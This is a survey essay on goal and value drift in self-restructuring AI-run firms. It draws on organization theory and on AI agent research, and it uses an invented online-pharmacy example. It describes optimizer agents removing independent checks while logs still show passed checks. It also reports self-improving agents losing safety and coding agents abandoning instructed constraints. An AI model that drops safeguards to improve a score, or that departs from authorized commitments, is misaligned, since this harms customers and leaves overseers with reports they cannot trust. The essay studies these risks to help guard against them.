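# Goal and value drift in AI-run organizations that keep restructuring themselves

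## What a self-restructuring AI-run firm is, and what counts as drift

An AI-run firm is an organization in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the decisions, including decisions about its own structure. Structure means who does what, who may decide what, who sees what, and in what order work and checks happen. A restructuring is any lasting change to that structure, from a new review rule to a new set of roles. Human firms restructure slowly, because people have to learn new jobs and managers have to agree. Much of that delay disappears with AI agents, because editing a text file can reassign them. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, counted 5,006 different role names among eight agents that were free to pick a new role for each task.

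A firm that can restructure itself every hour may stop keeping a promise without anyone deciding to drop it. A customer who relied on a promise in January may be dealing in March with an organization whose roles, procedures and underlying models have all changed.

Existing systems have some features of such a firm. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI organisation" as a self-governing system of varied agents with structured coordination, managed lifecycles and "experience-driven evolution". The paper's own system, OneManCompany, has one human, the chief executive. When a project needs a skill the company lacks, a human-resources agent searches a market of ready-made agents, shortlists candidates and asks the chief executive to approve the hire. Agents are evaluated periodically, and an automated process removes those that keep failing. The system revises its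 standard operating procedures in a review after each project and carries them over to later projects, along with an editable set of company culture rules. Full autonomy was still an aspiration when *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field, so a firm with no human approval at any stage remains a limiting case.

### The parts that an edit can reach

An agent is a program, built around a language model, that runs in a loop. It takes in an observation, retrieves relevant memories, reasons, plans, acts through a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, and stores the result. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the agent along these lines. Because the agent stores results, it can act differently tomorrow even if no one has changed it. Much of what makes one agent a bookkeeper and another a buyer is text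 and code outside the model, which another agent can edit.

Gao and colleagues describe a system of agents by its architecture and by the model, context (prompt and memory) and tools at each point in that architecture. For a firm, it helps to divide these components further.

| Part | What it settles | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The duties and limits in each agent's prompt | Deleting the line "ask before issuing a refund" |
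| Roles | Which agent holds which duties and powers | Giving two jobs to one agent |
| Routing | The order of steps, and who receives whose output | Sending finished work straight to the customer |
| Memory | What agents retain from earlier work | Condensing a year of complaints into one line |
| Tools | The actions open to an agent | Adding write access to the customer database |
| Review rules | Which work needs a check, and from whom | Checking one case in twenty instead of every case |
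| Model weights | The trained parameters behind an agent's behavior | Retraining the model or swapping it for another |

Model weights differ from the rest because the firm may not control them. A firm that buys a model as a service relies on the model's name, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider can change what that name refers to without involving the firm. Part of the organization can therefore change without any restructuring decision.

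Many of the edits described in the research literature are temporary. According to Qi and colleagues, methods that rearrange teams and communication links typically build a structure for a single task and dissolve it afterwards, whereas shared memory persists across tasks. A temporary team can cause a restructuring if its lessons enter the shared memory and steer later work, but the team is not itself a restructuring.

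### How automated workflow search works

A workflow is a set sequence of calls to language models, joined by code. Engineers used to write workflows by hand. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, turned the job into a search problem:

W* = arg max G(W, T), over all workflows W within the search's reach

T is the task, and G is an evaluation function that returns a number, such as the share of math problems a workflow answers correctly. W* is the workflow with the highest G. AFlow starts with an almost empty workflow and a set of validation problems with known answers, then repeats one cycle.

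1. *Pick a starting point.* The program draws one workflow from among the best so far and the blank original. Candidate i has the probability P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − m)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − m)), where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the candidate's score and m is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance and the second favors high scorers, with λ setting the balance between them and α the weight of score differences. Weaker designs stay in play, which helps the search escape dead ends.
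2. *Propose a change.* A language model, the optimizer, reads the chosen workflow, the record of earlier edits to it and their effects, and logs of its answers. The optimizer's prompt permits it to "add, modify, or delete nodes, parameters, or prompts", a node being one call to a model. It makes a single modification per round.
3. *Run it.* The program executes the new workflow five times on the validation problems.
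4. *Score it, then keep or discard it.* If the average score beats the best so far, the new workflow takes over as the best. If not, the old one stands. In both cases the edit and its result go into the record that the optimizer will read in later rounds.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the leading workflows stop changing. No person has to approve a round. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about 44 US dollars for a complete AFlow run. Later work such as *FlowScout* (2026) develops the approach further, searching over workflows that combine model calls with calls to outside tools.

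AFlow optimized workflows on benchmarks with known answers. A firm that applied the same loop to its daily business would have to choose its own G, perhaps cost per order or complaints per week, and that score would protect only what it measures. If two workflows score the same and only one contains a safeguard, the search won't favor the one with the safeguard. If the safeguard worsens the score, the search will tend to remove it. In an AFlow experiment on school mathematics problems, the optimizer added a review step that altered answers without any further reasoning. Accuracy fell, and the final workflow did not include the step. Leaving it out was right, but the same procedure would also drop a good review step whose benefits lay outside the test problems.

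A firm can respond by adding a safety test to the score, which helps only with harms the test can detect. It can also bar the search from changing certain things. AFlow's designers fixed the choice of model, the randomness of its output and the output format, so no round of the search could alter them. A protected rule is one that the organization's own procedure for changing itself may not edit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that some such protection is needed. It reports safety losses in self-improving agents along every route of self-improvement tested, including AFlow's workflow search, without any attacker.

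The procedure for making changes can itself be changed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the program that solves tasks and the program that modifies it into a single editable body of code, so the system can rewrite how it makes future edits. In their main experiments, they kept the evaluation and the rule for selecting which versions to build on fixed, partly for safety. In preliminary work, they also let the system change the selection rule. They log every code change and evaluation for audit, but warn that such systems could evolve far faster than humans can audit them.

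### An invented example: the pharmacy

The example here is an online pharmacy run by agents. The pharmacy and all figures about it are invented. Agents take orders, read prescriptions, direct warehouse machines to fill packages, and answer customers. An optimizer agent improves the workflow the way AFlow does. A human owner wrote the founding rules, and only the owner may change them.

The pharmacy has a commitment never to sell patient data, although data brokers would pay well for it. A commitment is a promise that an organization must keep even when breaking it would be profitable. The pharmacy also has a norm that agents report their own mistakes. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that members follow and enforce without needing a written rule. As a safety practice, an agent that did not fill an order checks it before dispatch. A safety practice is a regular action that prevents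 or catches harm.

The commitment, the norm and the safety practice depend on different parts of the firm, so different edits endanger them. The commitment depends on an instruction and on limits to who can export the database. The norm may exist only in shared memory, where agents find examples of earlier reports and of how colleagues responded, so a routine clean-up of old incidents could weaken it without changing any rule. The safety practice depends on routing and roles.

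The optimizer now looks for savings. Its score combines cost per order, speed and wrong packages. Because two agents read every prescription, it proposes that one agent fill and check the order in the same run. The founding rule stays in the rulebook unchanged. The dispatch software still requires a signature from the role "checker", and the merged agent now holds both roles and supplies it. The log still shows a passed check for every order. But if the agent misreads 0.5 mg as 5 mg, it now checks the package against its own misreading and approves it.

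The score is unlikely to reveal the loss. Suppose the filler misreads one prescription in 1,000 and an independent checker catches nine out of ten misreadings, so one order in 10,000 ships with the wrong package. If the merged agent catches only one in ten of its own misreadings, nine orders in 10,000 ship wrong. The optimizer tests its proposal on 200 past orders, and in more than four out of five such tests, neither version ships a wrong package. The error scores then tie, and the optimizer chooses the merged version because it is cheaper. At 10,000 orders a day, the pharmacy goes from about one wrong package daily to about nine. This happens even though the score counts wrong packages, because the test sample is too small to reliably detect the increase.

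### Drift and authorized change

Goal drift is an unauthorized shift over time in what an agent or organization actually pursues, measured against a stated reference. Value drift is an unauthorized shift in the limits and priorities that govern how it pursues its goals. If the pharmacy came to maximize the number of packages instead of getting the right medicine to patients, its goal would have drifted. The merger of filler and checker fits value drift better, because the pharmacy still aims to deliver the right medicine but now puts speed ahead of an independent check.

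Both definitions need a reference point, and research on single agents shows how one can work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its originally instructed goal over time. They put agents in a simulated stock-trading firm and compared each run under pressure with a baseline run without it. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They gave a separate score for inaction, such as failing to sell holdings that no longer fit the goal. Omissions matter for safety practices too, which usually lapse because somebody stops doing something.

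Goals and values can also conflict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents more readily abandoned instructed constraints that opposed security or privacy than they abandoned security and privacy themselves. An observer might applaud some of those departures, but they are still drift if nobody with the authority to approve them did so, because drift means an unauthorized change, whether its result is good or bad.

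Whether the pharmacy's merger is drift therefore depends on who authorized it and on the reference in force at the time. If the optimizer had authority only over routing, the merger is drift, because it removed a safety practice that the optimizer had no authority to remove. If the owner read the proposal, understood that the independent check would disappear, and signed, the merger is an authorized change, though perhaps a reckless one, and the reference needs a new version with a new date. The case is harder if the owner approved only a one-line summary reading "merge two steps, lower cost". This also seems to be drift, because the owner approved a saving without being told what it would remove.

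The reference for judging drift has to be a dated statement of goals, commitments and practices, with older versions that the firm cannot alter. If a firm could freely rewrite the statement of its own commitments, it could never drift, because it could always make the latest version match its conduct. Dochkina proposes a related division of authority, in which only humans change the mission and values, the system proposes changes to standards for humans to approve, and the system alone adjusts its coordination settings. The merger in the pharmacy example would be hard to classify under such a scheme, because it looks like an adjustment to coordination settings but in effect changes a standard.

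A change log is useful evidence, but it can't establish on its own whether drift has occurred. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks an agent in production and measures both its total movement and the part that the change log does not explain. For the rate of critical failures, a typical week's movement (one standard deviation) was 0.93 percentage points, or 0.76 after allowing for logged changes. The study does not attribute the remainder to drift in the agent, because a configuration change could have reached production without being logged. The pharmacy's change, by contrast, was fully logged but still unauthorized. A high reading on a drift meter is not proof by itself either. *Recursive Governance* (2026) expects some threshold crossings even under entirely benign operation, so it responds to a mild one with a review instead of taking the agent offline.

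*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) dates the start of drift to the first step at which an agent adopts an unauthorized role, introduces an unauthorized objective or acts on unsupported evidence. Preparatory steps count only if they themselves change the authorized course. By that rule, the pharmacy's drift starts with the merger, not when somebody later notices that wrong packages have become more common. The date may be less clear in a real firm. *Auditing a Moving Target* reviews research on information systems that has found that drift does not result from a single decision. The filler and checker might first share a memory, then a prompt, then a signature, and nobody would have thought to stop any one of these edits.

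### Drift in the members and drift in the organization

When the pharmacy merged its two roles, the organization drifted even though no individual agent's dispositions changed. The model and the instruction to check with care stayed the same, and an examiner who questioned the agents one by one would hear each recite the rule correctly.

Conversely, a member can drift while the organization's output does not. Suppose the provider updates the model, and the agent that fills the pharmacy's orders becomes more willing to guess at an illegible dose. If a separate checker still catches the guesses, the pharmacy's output stays the same. How long this lasts depends on the checker. If it runs on the same updated model, it may accept the same guesses, which would make it less independent than it appears on the organization chart.

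Experimental evidence supports distinguishing the individual agents from the firm. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, using simulated consultancies in which managers and specialists exchange email and one agent writes the final proposal. The study compares groups with individuals, not earlier and later versions of one group, so it does not measure drift. It does mean that good conduct by agents tested alone is weak evidence of how the firm they make up will behave.

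## Theory of the firm: how routines, memory and inertia hold commitments in place

Agents that behave well alone can behave worse as a firm, so a firm's stability must depend partly on how its members work together. Economists and sociologists who study human firms have long looked to routines to explain that stability. A routine is a regular, predictable pattern of action that several members of an organization carry out together, such as the way a pharmacy receives, fills, checks and sends out a prescription. Most of the theory concerns productivity and survival, and little of it covers promises or safety. But the forces that keep an outdated production method in place can also keep a second check in place, so the theory gives some idea of what an AI-run firm might lose.

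### Routines as memory, truce and target

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the best-known account in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued against the textbook model of a firm that considers every option and picks the most profitable. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that they drew on observations of large companies, which set prices and output mostly by standard operating procedures and local negotiation, without calculating the best choice. In Nelson and Winter's theory, routines play roughly the part that genes play in biology. They persist and occasionally mutate, and the profitable ones spread as the firms that use them grow.

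On this account, a firm remembers how to do something mainly by doing it. Each member knows a part and reacts to signals from the others. For example, when the filler puts a tray on the counter, the checker picks it up. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it into words, so a manual captures only part of a routine. Winter distinguishes the "nominal routine", the written procedure, from the true routine, the behavior that actually recurs. If a firm stops using a routine for long enough, its members forget their parts or leave, and the manual alone may not restore it.

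Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce. Members of a firm want different things, such as an easier pace, a bigger budget or more output. Once a routine is running, people know roughly how much work they owe and what their colleagues will put up with, and they stop fighting over these terms. Proposing a change can restart the fight, so people avoid proposing even changes that would benefit the firm.

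Keeping a routine going still takes work, because staff leave, machines wear out and supplies vary, all of which can disrupt it. Managers use the routine as a target for control when they train people to follow it, watch for deviations and correct them. Firms also use it as a target for copying. A firm that opens a second branch can send staff to the first to see how the work is done, and send them back if the copy fails. A competitor without that access has to guess at the parts it can't see.

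However, competition among firms does not necessarily favor the best routines. In his doctoral thesis, Winter examined Milton Friedman's argument that natural selection would leave only firms that behave as if they maximized profit. In Winter's simple models of an industry, this outcome depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. There is even less reason to expect competition to preserve a safety check whose benefits customers cannot see.

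Suppose people ran the pharmacy from the earlier example, and someone proposed merging the jobs of filler and checker. The staff would need retraining. The checkers would object to losing their posts, and the fillers might refuse the extra liability. A supervisor used to seeing two signatures would notice when one was missing. All this could keep the check in place even if nobody cared much about why it existed.

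### How experience turns into rules

Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that organizations draw conclusions from their history and encode them in routines, a term they use to include rules, technologies and shared beliefs. New members learn these routines without the history behind them. A new pharmacist, for example, double-checks children's doses because a rule requires it, and may never hear about the accident that led to the rule. A lesson can therefore stay in use after everyone who learned it firsthand has left, but there may then be nobody to defend it when a manager proposes dropping it.

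Practice makes a routine cheaper, which can lock an organization in. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s found that labor cost fell with the number of airframes built, roughly as

Cₙ = C₁ · n⁻ᵃ

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Cₙ the cost of the nth, and a the speed of learning. Take two ways of checking an order, both with a = 0.2. The old one took 10 minutes at first and takes 2.5 minutes after 1,000 uses. The new one takes 8 minutes the first time. With equal practice the new method would take only 2 minutes, but it needs about 330 uses just to draw level. A firm that compares the two today keeps the old method and never gets the practice that would reveal the better one. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. It can also shelter a good practice, because a check that staff have carried out thousands of times costs little and any replacement looks slow.

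Organizations forget as well. Members recall recent and frequently used routines more easily than old ones, and lessons disappear when too many newcomers arrive for experienced members to teach. Levitt and March also warn that an organization that keeps making small changes alters each situation before it has seen enough to understand it, and they expect "random drift rather than improvement". Evidence is scarcest for rare events with grave consequences, which most safety practices are meant to prevent.

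### Why selection may favor slow organizations

Structural inertia is an organization's resistance to changing its core features, or its slowness in changing them relative to its surroundings. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that competition favors inertia. Hannan writes in an account of his own research that they derived it "as a theorem in an evolutionary argument". The argument has five steps.

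1. Customers, investors and courts favor organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers the same quality every time. An accountable one can show which rules and decisions led to a result.
2. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to reproduce its structure from one day to the next, with the same roles, the same lines of authority and the same procedures.
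3. It does so by standardizing its routines and by institutionalization, which means that members come to take the arrangements for granted.
4. Standard routines and settled expectations make the structure hard to change.
5. Organizations without a reproducible structure fail more often, so the survivors tend to be inert.

In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) restatement of the theory, the standardization that lets an organization reproduce its structure also creates strong pressure against changing it. Under the theory, inert organizations survive, but they are not necessarily good ones. The theory also predicts that trying to change an organization's core raises its risk of failure, and many field studies have since tested this prediction.

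The 1984 paper listed four core features of an organization: its mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) judged that list unfounded. They proposed to measure how central a feature is by how many other changes are forced when it changes.

### Cascades and limited foresight

In the cascade model, an organization consists of units, and some units set rules that bind others. When one unit changes its structure, a unit below it may suddenly be breaking the new rules. That unit adapts, which may put further units in breach, and so on until no conflict is left. Let β be the probability that a change in one unit puts a unit directly below it in breach. Let R be a table of zeros and ones that records which unit binds which. The centrality of every unit is then

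c = βR**1** + β²R²**1** + β³R³**1** + …

where **1** is a column of ones. The first term counts the units directly below, the second counts the two-step paths to units further down, and each further step carries less weight. Hannan and colleagues prove that a unit's centrality equals the expected number of breaches that follow when it changes. Their three-unit examples show how the arrangement matters.

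| Arrangement of units A, B and C | Expected breaches when A changes | If β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A binds B and C separately | 2β | 1.00 |
| A binds B, and B binds C | β + β² | 0.75 |
| A binds B and C, and B also binds C | 2β + β² | 1.25 |

An organization's intricacy, I, is the average centrality of its units, and its viscosity, τ, is the average time a unit needs to resolve a breach. After a change in a randomly chosen unit, the expected total time that units spend reorganizing is τ × I. During that time the organization misses opportunities, its resources grow more slowly, and its risk of failure rises.

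When a unit resolves a breach, it looks for a nearby adjustment and stops at the first one that works. This matters for safeguards because the unit takes the original change as given. In the pharmacy's merger, giving the merged agent the checker's role immediately met the dispatch software's requirement, and nothing in that search prompted a review of the merger itself. Some breaches also come from what the theorists call hidden codes, which are conditional rules whose condition has not arisen for so long that people have forgotten them. An example is "if a manufacturer recalls a drug, phone every patient who received it". A restructuring can remove the only role able to carry out such a rule, and nobody notices until the rule is needed.

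People who start a change rarely see all the connections between units. An extension of the model defines opacity as the gap between a unit's true centrality and its centrality as the initiator sees it. If A does not know that B binds C in the third arrangement above, A expects 1.00 breaches, but the true average is 1.25. The model also assumes that unforeseen breaches take longer to resolve, so managers underestimate both how many follow-up changes will be needed and how long those changes will take. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derive that selection favors inertia more strongly when organizations are intricate and opaque.

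The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 during a long reorganization. It was merging its old banking business with a securities arm, and the new reporting lines left it unclear who supervised Nicholas Leeson, a trader in Singapore. Leeson both made and settled his own trades, so he was checking his own work. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister partly blamed confusion from the reorganization. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because a trader who settles his own trades is a danger in a stable bank too.

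### The view that routines are always changing

Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, began with the view assumed so far in this section, that a routine stays the same unless something disturbs it, but gave it up. She wanted to know what keeps routines stable, so she chose five that seemed unlikely to change, all annual procedures in the student housing department of a large American university. After four years and about 1,750 hours of observation, participation and conversation, she reported that most of them had changed substantially. For example, students who wanted a job at first applied separately to every residence hall, but by the end they sent one application to a central screening and received a single offer.

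Much of the change came from within, as staff saw that the last round had fallen short of what they wanted or had opened up new possibilities, and did it differently the next time. Feldman and Brian Pentland built this into a general theory in 2003. They separate the abstract pattern that people have in mind when they say "the hiring routine" from its particular performances, and argue that the pattern exists only because people keep performing it. Every performance requires some adaptation to circumstances. On this view, people have to achieve stability each time, so it needs explaining as much as change does.

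Feldman's study seriously challenges inertia theory because it rests on close observation of what people did, while the other theories rest largely on argument. But Feldman studied only one organization and deliberately chose routines that leave people discretion. The hiring routine also kept its basic sequence, in which students applied, were screened and interviewed, and received an offer or a rejection. Feldman and the inertia theorists may therefore be describing different levels of the same thing.

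For safety practices, the most important part of Feldman's account is that "people who think and feel and care" make the changes. A housing officer who redesigns the application form knows what hiring is for and is unlikely to drop the interviews by accident. If that knowledge keeps a routine serving its purpose as it changes, an AI-run firm needs a substitute for it, and slowing the firm down would not provide one.

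As Winter recounts, Nicolai Foss and Teppo Felin raised a more basic objection in 2005. They opposed explaining firms by entities that exist only at the level of the organization, and called for explanations that start from individuals. If they are right, an evolutionary theory of the firm may not need routines and could work with the choices of members and selection among firms. Winter replies that the 1982 book did start from individuals, but from their habits and skills instead of their calculations. He points to an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) in which pairs of people developed a joint routine. Its results suggest that such routines reside in procedural memory, which stores skills. The evidence from AI agents gives some support to keeping an organizational level of explanation, since simulated consultancies behaved differently from the same kind of agents working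 alone, but it does not show that routines cause the difference.

### How the mechanisms carry over to agents

Recent authors who apply organization theory to AI agents tend to warn against adopting all of it. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Such a group divides up work, coordinates it and repeats recognizable routines, but it runs on prompts, memory, tools and permissions, whereas a human organization also depends on trust, professional identity and moral responsibility. A reviewer agent reviews because of its instructions and permissions, and it belongs to no profession that would object if the reviewing stopped. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the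 human organization they imitate, partly because they do not keep consistently to their assigned roles over long exchanges.

Tacit skill does much less to stabilize an AI-run firm than a human one. Agents have abilities that nobody can write down, because these lie in the model's weights. But the same model can fill orders, check them or keep the books, so its skill does not tie the firm to any one division of labor. For the same reason, agents need less retraining. A new prompt takes effect on the next run, whereas human staff would need weeks of practice, during which somebody might notice a flaw in the plan. The competency trap is also weaker, since a firm can test a new workflow hundreds of times on past orders before adopting it. Some of the trap remains if engineers have tuned every prompt to the old workflow.

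The truce largely disappears because agents, as Liu notes, do not defend their status or form informal coalitions. If the pharmacy's optimizer abolishes the checker, the checker does not organize the other agents against the decision. Agents may still resist some changes. The coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* held on to security and privacy more firmly than to instructions that opposed them. This resistance comes from the model's training and covers the values its developer chose. Training may not protect a firm's own commitments, such as two separate readings of every prescription.

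A human routine fades when nobody uses it, but an agent can follow an instruction that has gone unused for a year as readily as yesterday's, provided the instruction reaches its prompt. Whether an instruction survives then depends less on use and more on retrieval. A memory system that ranks entries by how recently or how often agents used them would recreate the human pattern of forgetting, and the rule about drug recalls would rank near the bottom. Exceptions pose another risk. Levitt and March observe that organizations declare some exceptions not to be precedents, which lets them bend a rule once without changing it. An agent that finds last month's exception in shared memory without that label may treat it as normal practice.

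The lessons a firm records may strongly shape its later behavior. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), simulated firms of language-model agents operated through successive technological eras, and each kept a "playbook" of lessons. One firm's fifteen lessons all concerned procedure, such as setting the conditions for abandoning a project before testing it. That firm kept its name for six eras and changed its business only three times, each time extending the same method. Three other firms, whose lessons described markets, re-founded themselves at every transition. With only four firms, the pattern could be chance, and nobody swapped the playbooks to see whether behavior followed. Still, the pattern fits Levitt and March's idea that encoded experience governs later action, and it suggests that lessons about how to work may keep a firm more stable than lessons about what to sell.

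In the cascade theory, viscosity affects how long a breach lasts but not how many breaches occur, so faster adaptation shortens breaches without making them rarer. Compare two invented firms, each with an intricacy of 3. The human firm restructures twice a year and needs 60 days to resolve each breach, which gives 2 × 3 × 60 = 360 days of reorganizing a year, or about one unit out of line at any moment. The AI-run firm restructures every half hour and resolves each breach in ten minutes, which gives 48 × 3 × 10 = 1,440 minutes a day, or again one unit at any moment. Its more frequent restructuring cancels out its faster repairs. The human firm resolves six breaches a year and the AI-run firm 144 a day, and each breach is another occasion for a local fix that quietly disables a check. Some of the theorems also stop applying, because Hannan and colleagues compare the failure risks of two organizations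 only where neither starts another change before the longer cascade has ended, and a firm that restructures every half hour would often violate that condition.

Agents could make it easier to foresee the effects of a restructuring. Before anyone abolishes the role of checker, an agent can search every prompt and permission in the firm for references to it, which no human manager could do from memory. But an agent can take in only so much text at once, a limit that *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares to the limited attention and memory of human decision-makers. And nobody can predict from a list of references alone how a model will behave once its instructions change.

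Hannan and Freeman's argument may need revising. They assumed that an organization has to keep its structure stable to account for its actions. An AI-run firm could in principle account for its actions even if its structure changed hourly, by logging every decision with the exact rules in force at the time. Reliability is harder to achieve without stability, because someone has to test each new structure before it can count as reliable, and detecting rare failures may take far more cases than the structure will ever handle.

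### Whether cheap change removes a safeguard

Friction protects a practice by making small savings not worth pursuing. Suppose merging the two jobs would save a human-run pharmacy $10,000 a year but cost $50,000 in retraining and disruption. The pharmacy would need five years to recover the cost and may well keep the jobs separate. If the same change costs an AI-run pharmacy a few dollars in testing, a saving of $100 is enough to justify it.

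Liu's experiments show how such savings can arise. He scored several arrangements of agents on an efficiency measure that penalizes coordination and checking. In the runs with commercial models, a single agent scored 81, a pipeline with a separate review step scored 40, and a group with shared memory scored 45. The shared-memory group produced slightly better work than the single agent (94 against 92 for quality), but an optimizer that maximized the efficiency measure would still choose the single agent. Each arrangement had only twelve runs, and the single agent succeeded every time, so these results are weak evidence about hard or dangerous work. In Liu's larger simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, shared memory beat the single agent on efficiency as well, but that result depends on the penalties and benefits he built into the simulation.

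But friction is a poor safeguard in other respects, because it preserves bad habits as well as good ones and delays fixes. If an accident shows that the pharmacy needs a third check for children's doses, an AI-run firm can add one within minutes, while a human firm may spend months hiring and training. Human routines also change a good deal despite friction, as they did in the housing department Feldman studied, so friction never gave full protection.

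The effect of easier change on a safeguard therefore depends on what drives the changes. If they are driven by a score that misses the harm, the organization will remove checks faster than it could when change was harder, unless a protected rule prevents it. Even if the score has no bias against safety, edits based on thin evidence will drift randomly, as Levitt and March describe. But the drift is probably tilted toward removing checks. A check delays every order, while its absence does no harm until something goes wrong, so the evidence for removing it arrives sooner than the evidence for restoring it.

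Hannan and Freeman's theory suggests that selection among firms could correct this in the long run, if customers abandoned unreliable pharmacies. But an AI-run firm could go through thousands of structures before enough customers noticed a problem, and until then it would keep or drop structures based on its own score.

### Whether exact copying can take its place

Optimists can argue that software does not need inertia because it has better ways to preserve commitments. A firm can copy an agent exactly, keep every rule in writing and return to an earlier version within seconds. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents, while human managers pass tacit knowledge from one to the next. The pharmacy could add an identical, well-designed check at every branch overnight, which Nelson and Winter's managers could never do.

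Copying guards against decay from forgetting and staff turnover, but not against deliberate edits, and it spreads bad edits as accurately as good ones. In human firms, imperfect copying leaves some variety, so one branch may keep a check that the others have dropped, and someone can compare their error rates. A firm that updates all its branches at once loses that comparison. Copies also tend to share mistakes, so Liu recommends that agents checking one another use different models, tools and sources of evidence.

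Copying a skill does not by itself transfer a duty either. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) shows this with a small simulation in which sixteen planning agents and their sixteen exact copies compete to carry out route-planning tasks under three sets of institutional rules. Under one set, an ordinary market, the copy counts as a new supplier that must complete the task and receives the payment. The copy's status is different under the other two sets, although the technical record of the work is identical. Every task succeeded, so no one in the simulation had to answer for a failure, as someone in a real firm would. If the pharmacy promises a customer never to sell her data and then replaces the agent that made the promise with a copy, the copy's ability to keep the promise does not determine whether it is obliged to.

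Human firms have no close equivalent to rollback. Hannan and colleagues explain that undoing a change can be extremely difficult because the ties that spread it may run only one way, from units that set rules to units that follow them. A firm that stores its whole structure in files can return every unit to its earlier state at once, whichever way those ties run. But it cannot recall packages it has shipped, and it may be unable to recover a model that the provider has withdrawn. Somebody also has to notice the problem and know which earlier version was sound. The pharmacy's log showed a passed check for every order after the merger, so nothing in it would have prompted a rollback.

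Two recent papers propose ways to build the missing structure deliberately. *Relic* (2026) says agent systems are in an "organizational stone age", in which capable individual agents invent new procedures for each task. It proposes executable protocols that fix who is responsible, what evidence is needed and who reviews it, and that also bind agents who join later. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a shared store of procedures for agents to consult, and holds that it cannot be created and maintained fully automatically, because its contents affect agents in every department. On that view, people would have to approve changes to the store, which would bring back some of the delay that agents had removed.

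## Studies of human organizations that changed their structure or members

Researchers have used business records to test Hannan and Freeman's prediction that organizations are more likely to fail after changing their core features, with mixed results. Survival is also an imperfect guide to whether an organization keeps its commitments, since an airline can stay in business for decades while neglecting maintenance. Small-group experiments and accident inquiries give more direct evidence about commitments, but they cover fewer and less typical organizations.

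### Restructuring and survival

Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985, during which 62 failed, either by closing or by merging into another company. They recorded 89 changes of strategy, of four kinds. Airlines widened or narrowed the range of what they carried, for example by adding freight to a passenger service, or widened or narrowed their range of businesses by buying or selling subsidiaries. For each kind, airlines that had made more changes were not significantly more likely to fail.

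Two years later, the same researchers and William Barnett reached a different result in a study of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett 1993). They found that a change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, and that the added risk then declined.

The two studies may differ partly because of how they counted changes. The airline study used the total number of changes an airline had made so far, so a change from last month weighed as much as one from nine years ago. If a change doubled a firm's monthly risk of failure from 1% to 2% for six months, the average monthly risk over the ten years after the change would rise only from 1% to 1.05%, which an analysis based on a running total could easily miss. The airline study was also small, with only ten cases of the rarest change, narrowing the range of businesses by selling subsidiaries. The estimated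 effect of that change on failure was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.56, which is compatible with no effect or a large added risk.

The effect also depends on the kind of change. Barnett and Glenn Carroll (1995) distinguish the disruption of making a change from the merits of the new arrangement. A change that disrupts an airline for a year but suits its market better may leave its chances of survival about the same. Earlier studies that Kelly and Amburgey review also gave mixed results. Among voluntary organizations in Toronto, changes of service area and of sponsor were associated with more failures, but changes of goals and of structure were not. Among California savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no clear effect. The Toronto result on structure is the closest to restructuring as defined here, and it does not support the theory.

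One explanation for the fading risk among newspapers is that a reorganized firm resembles a new one. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, judge that most of the evidence shows young organizations failing more often than old ones. One reason is that their members still have to learn their roles and how to work together. After a reorganization, experienced staff have to do the same. However, Singh and Lumsden also mention that the pattern could be statistical, because weak organizations die early and leave the strong ones behind. The same could happen after a reorganization, making the risk seem to fade even if nobody had learned anything.

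Both studies found that organizations tended to repeat changes they had already made. An airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, and so was a newspaper, especially soon afterwards. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that organizations with experience of change may develop routines for handling it, which could explain why the airlines were not measurably harmed. They did not test this, and they studied only changes of strategy, leaving out changes to goals, lines of authority and technology.

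### Routines and norms when members leave

An organization can keep its structure while its members change. Whether a practice survives then depends partly on where the organization stores it. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan had pairs of people play a card game that neither player could win alone. In *Routines, hierarchies of problems, procedural behaviour*, Egidi repeated the experiment with many pairs and describes the task as one in which the players share a final goal, but each has to discover which intermediate steps are theirs and fit them to the partner's moves.

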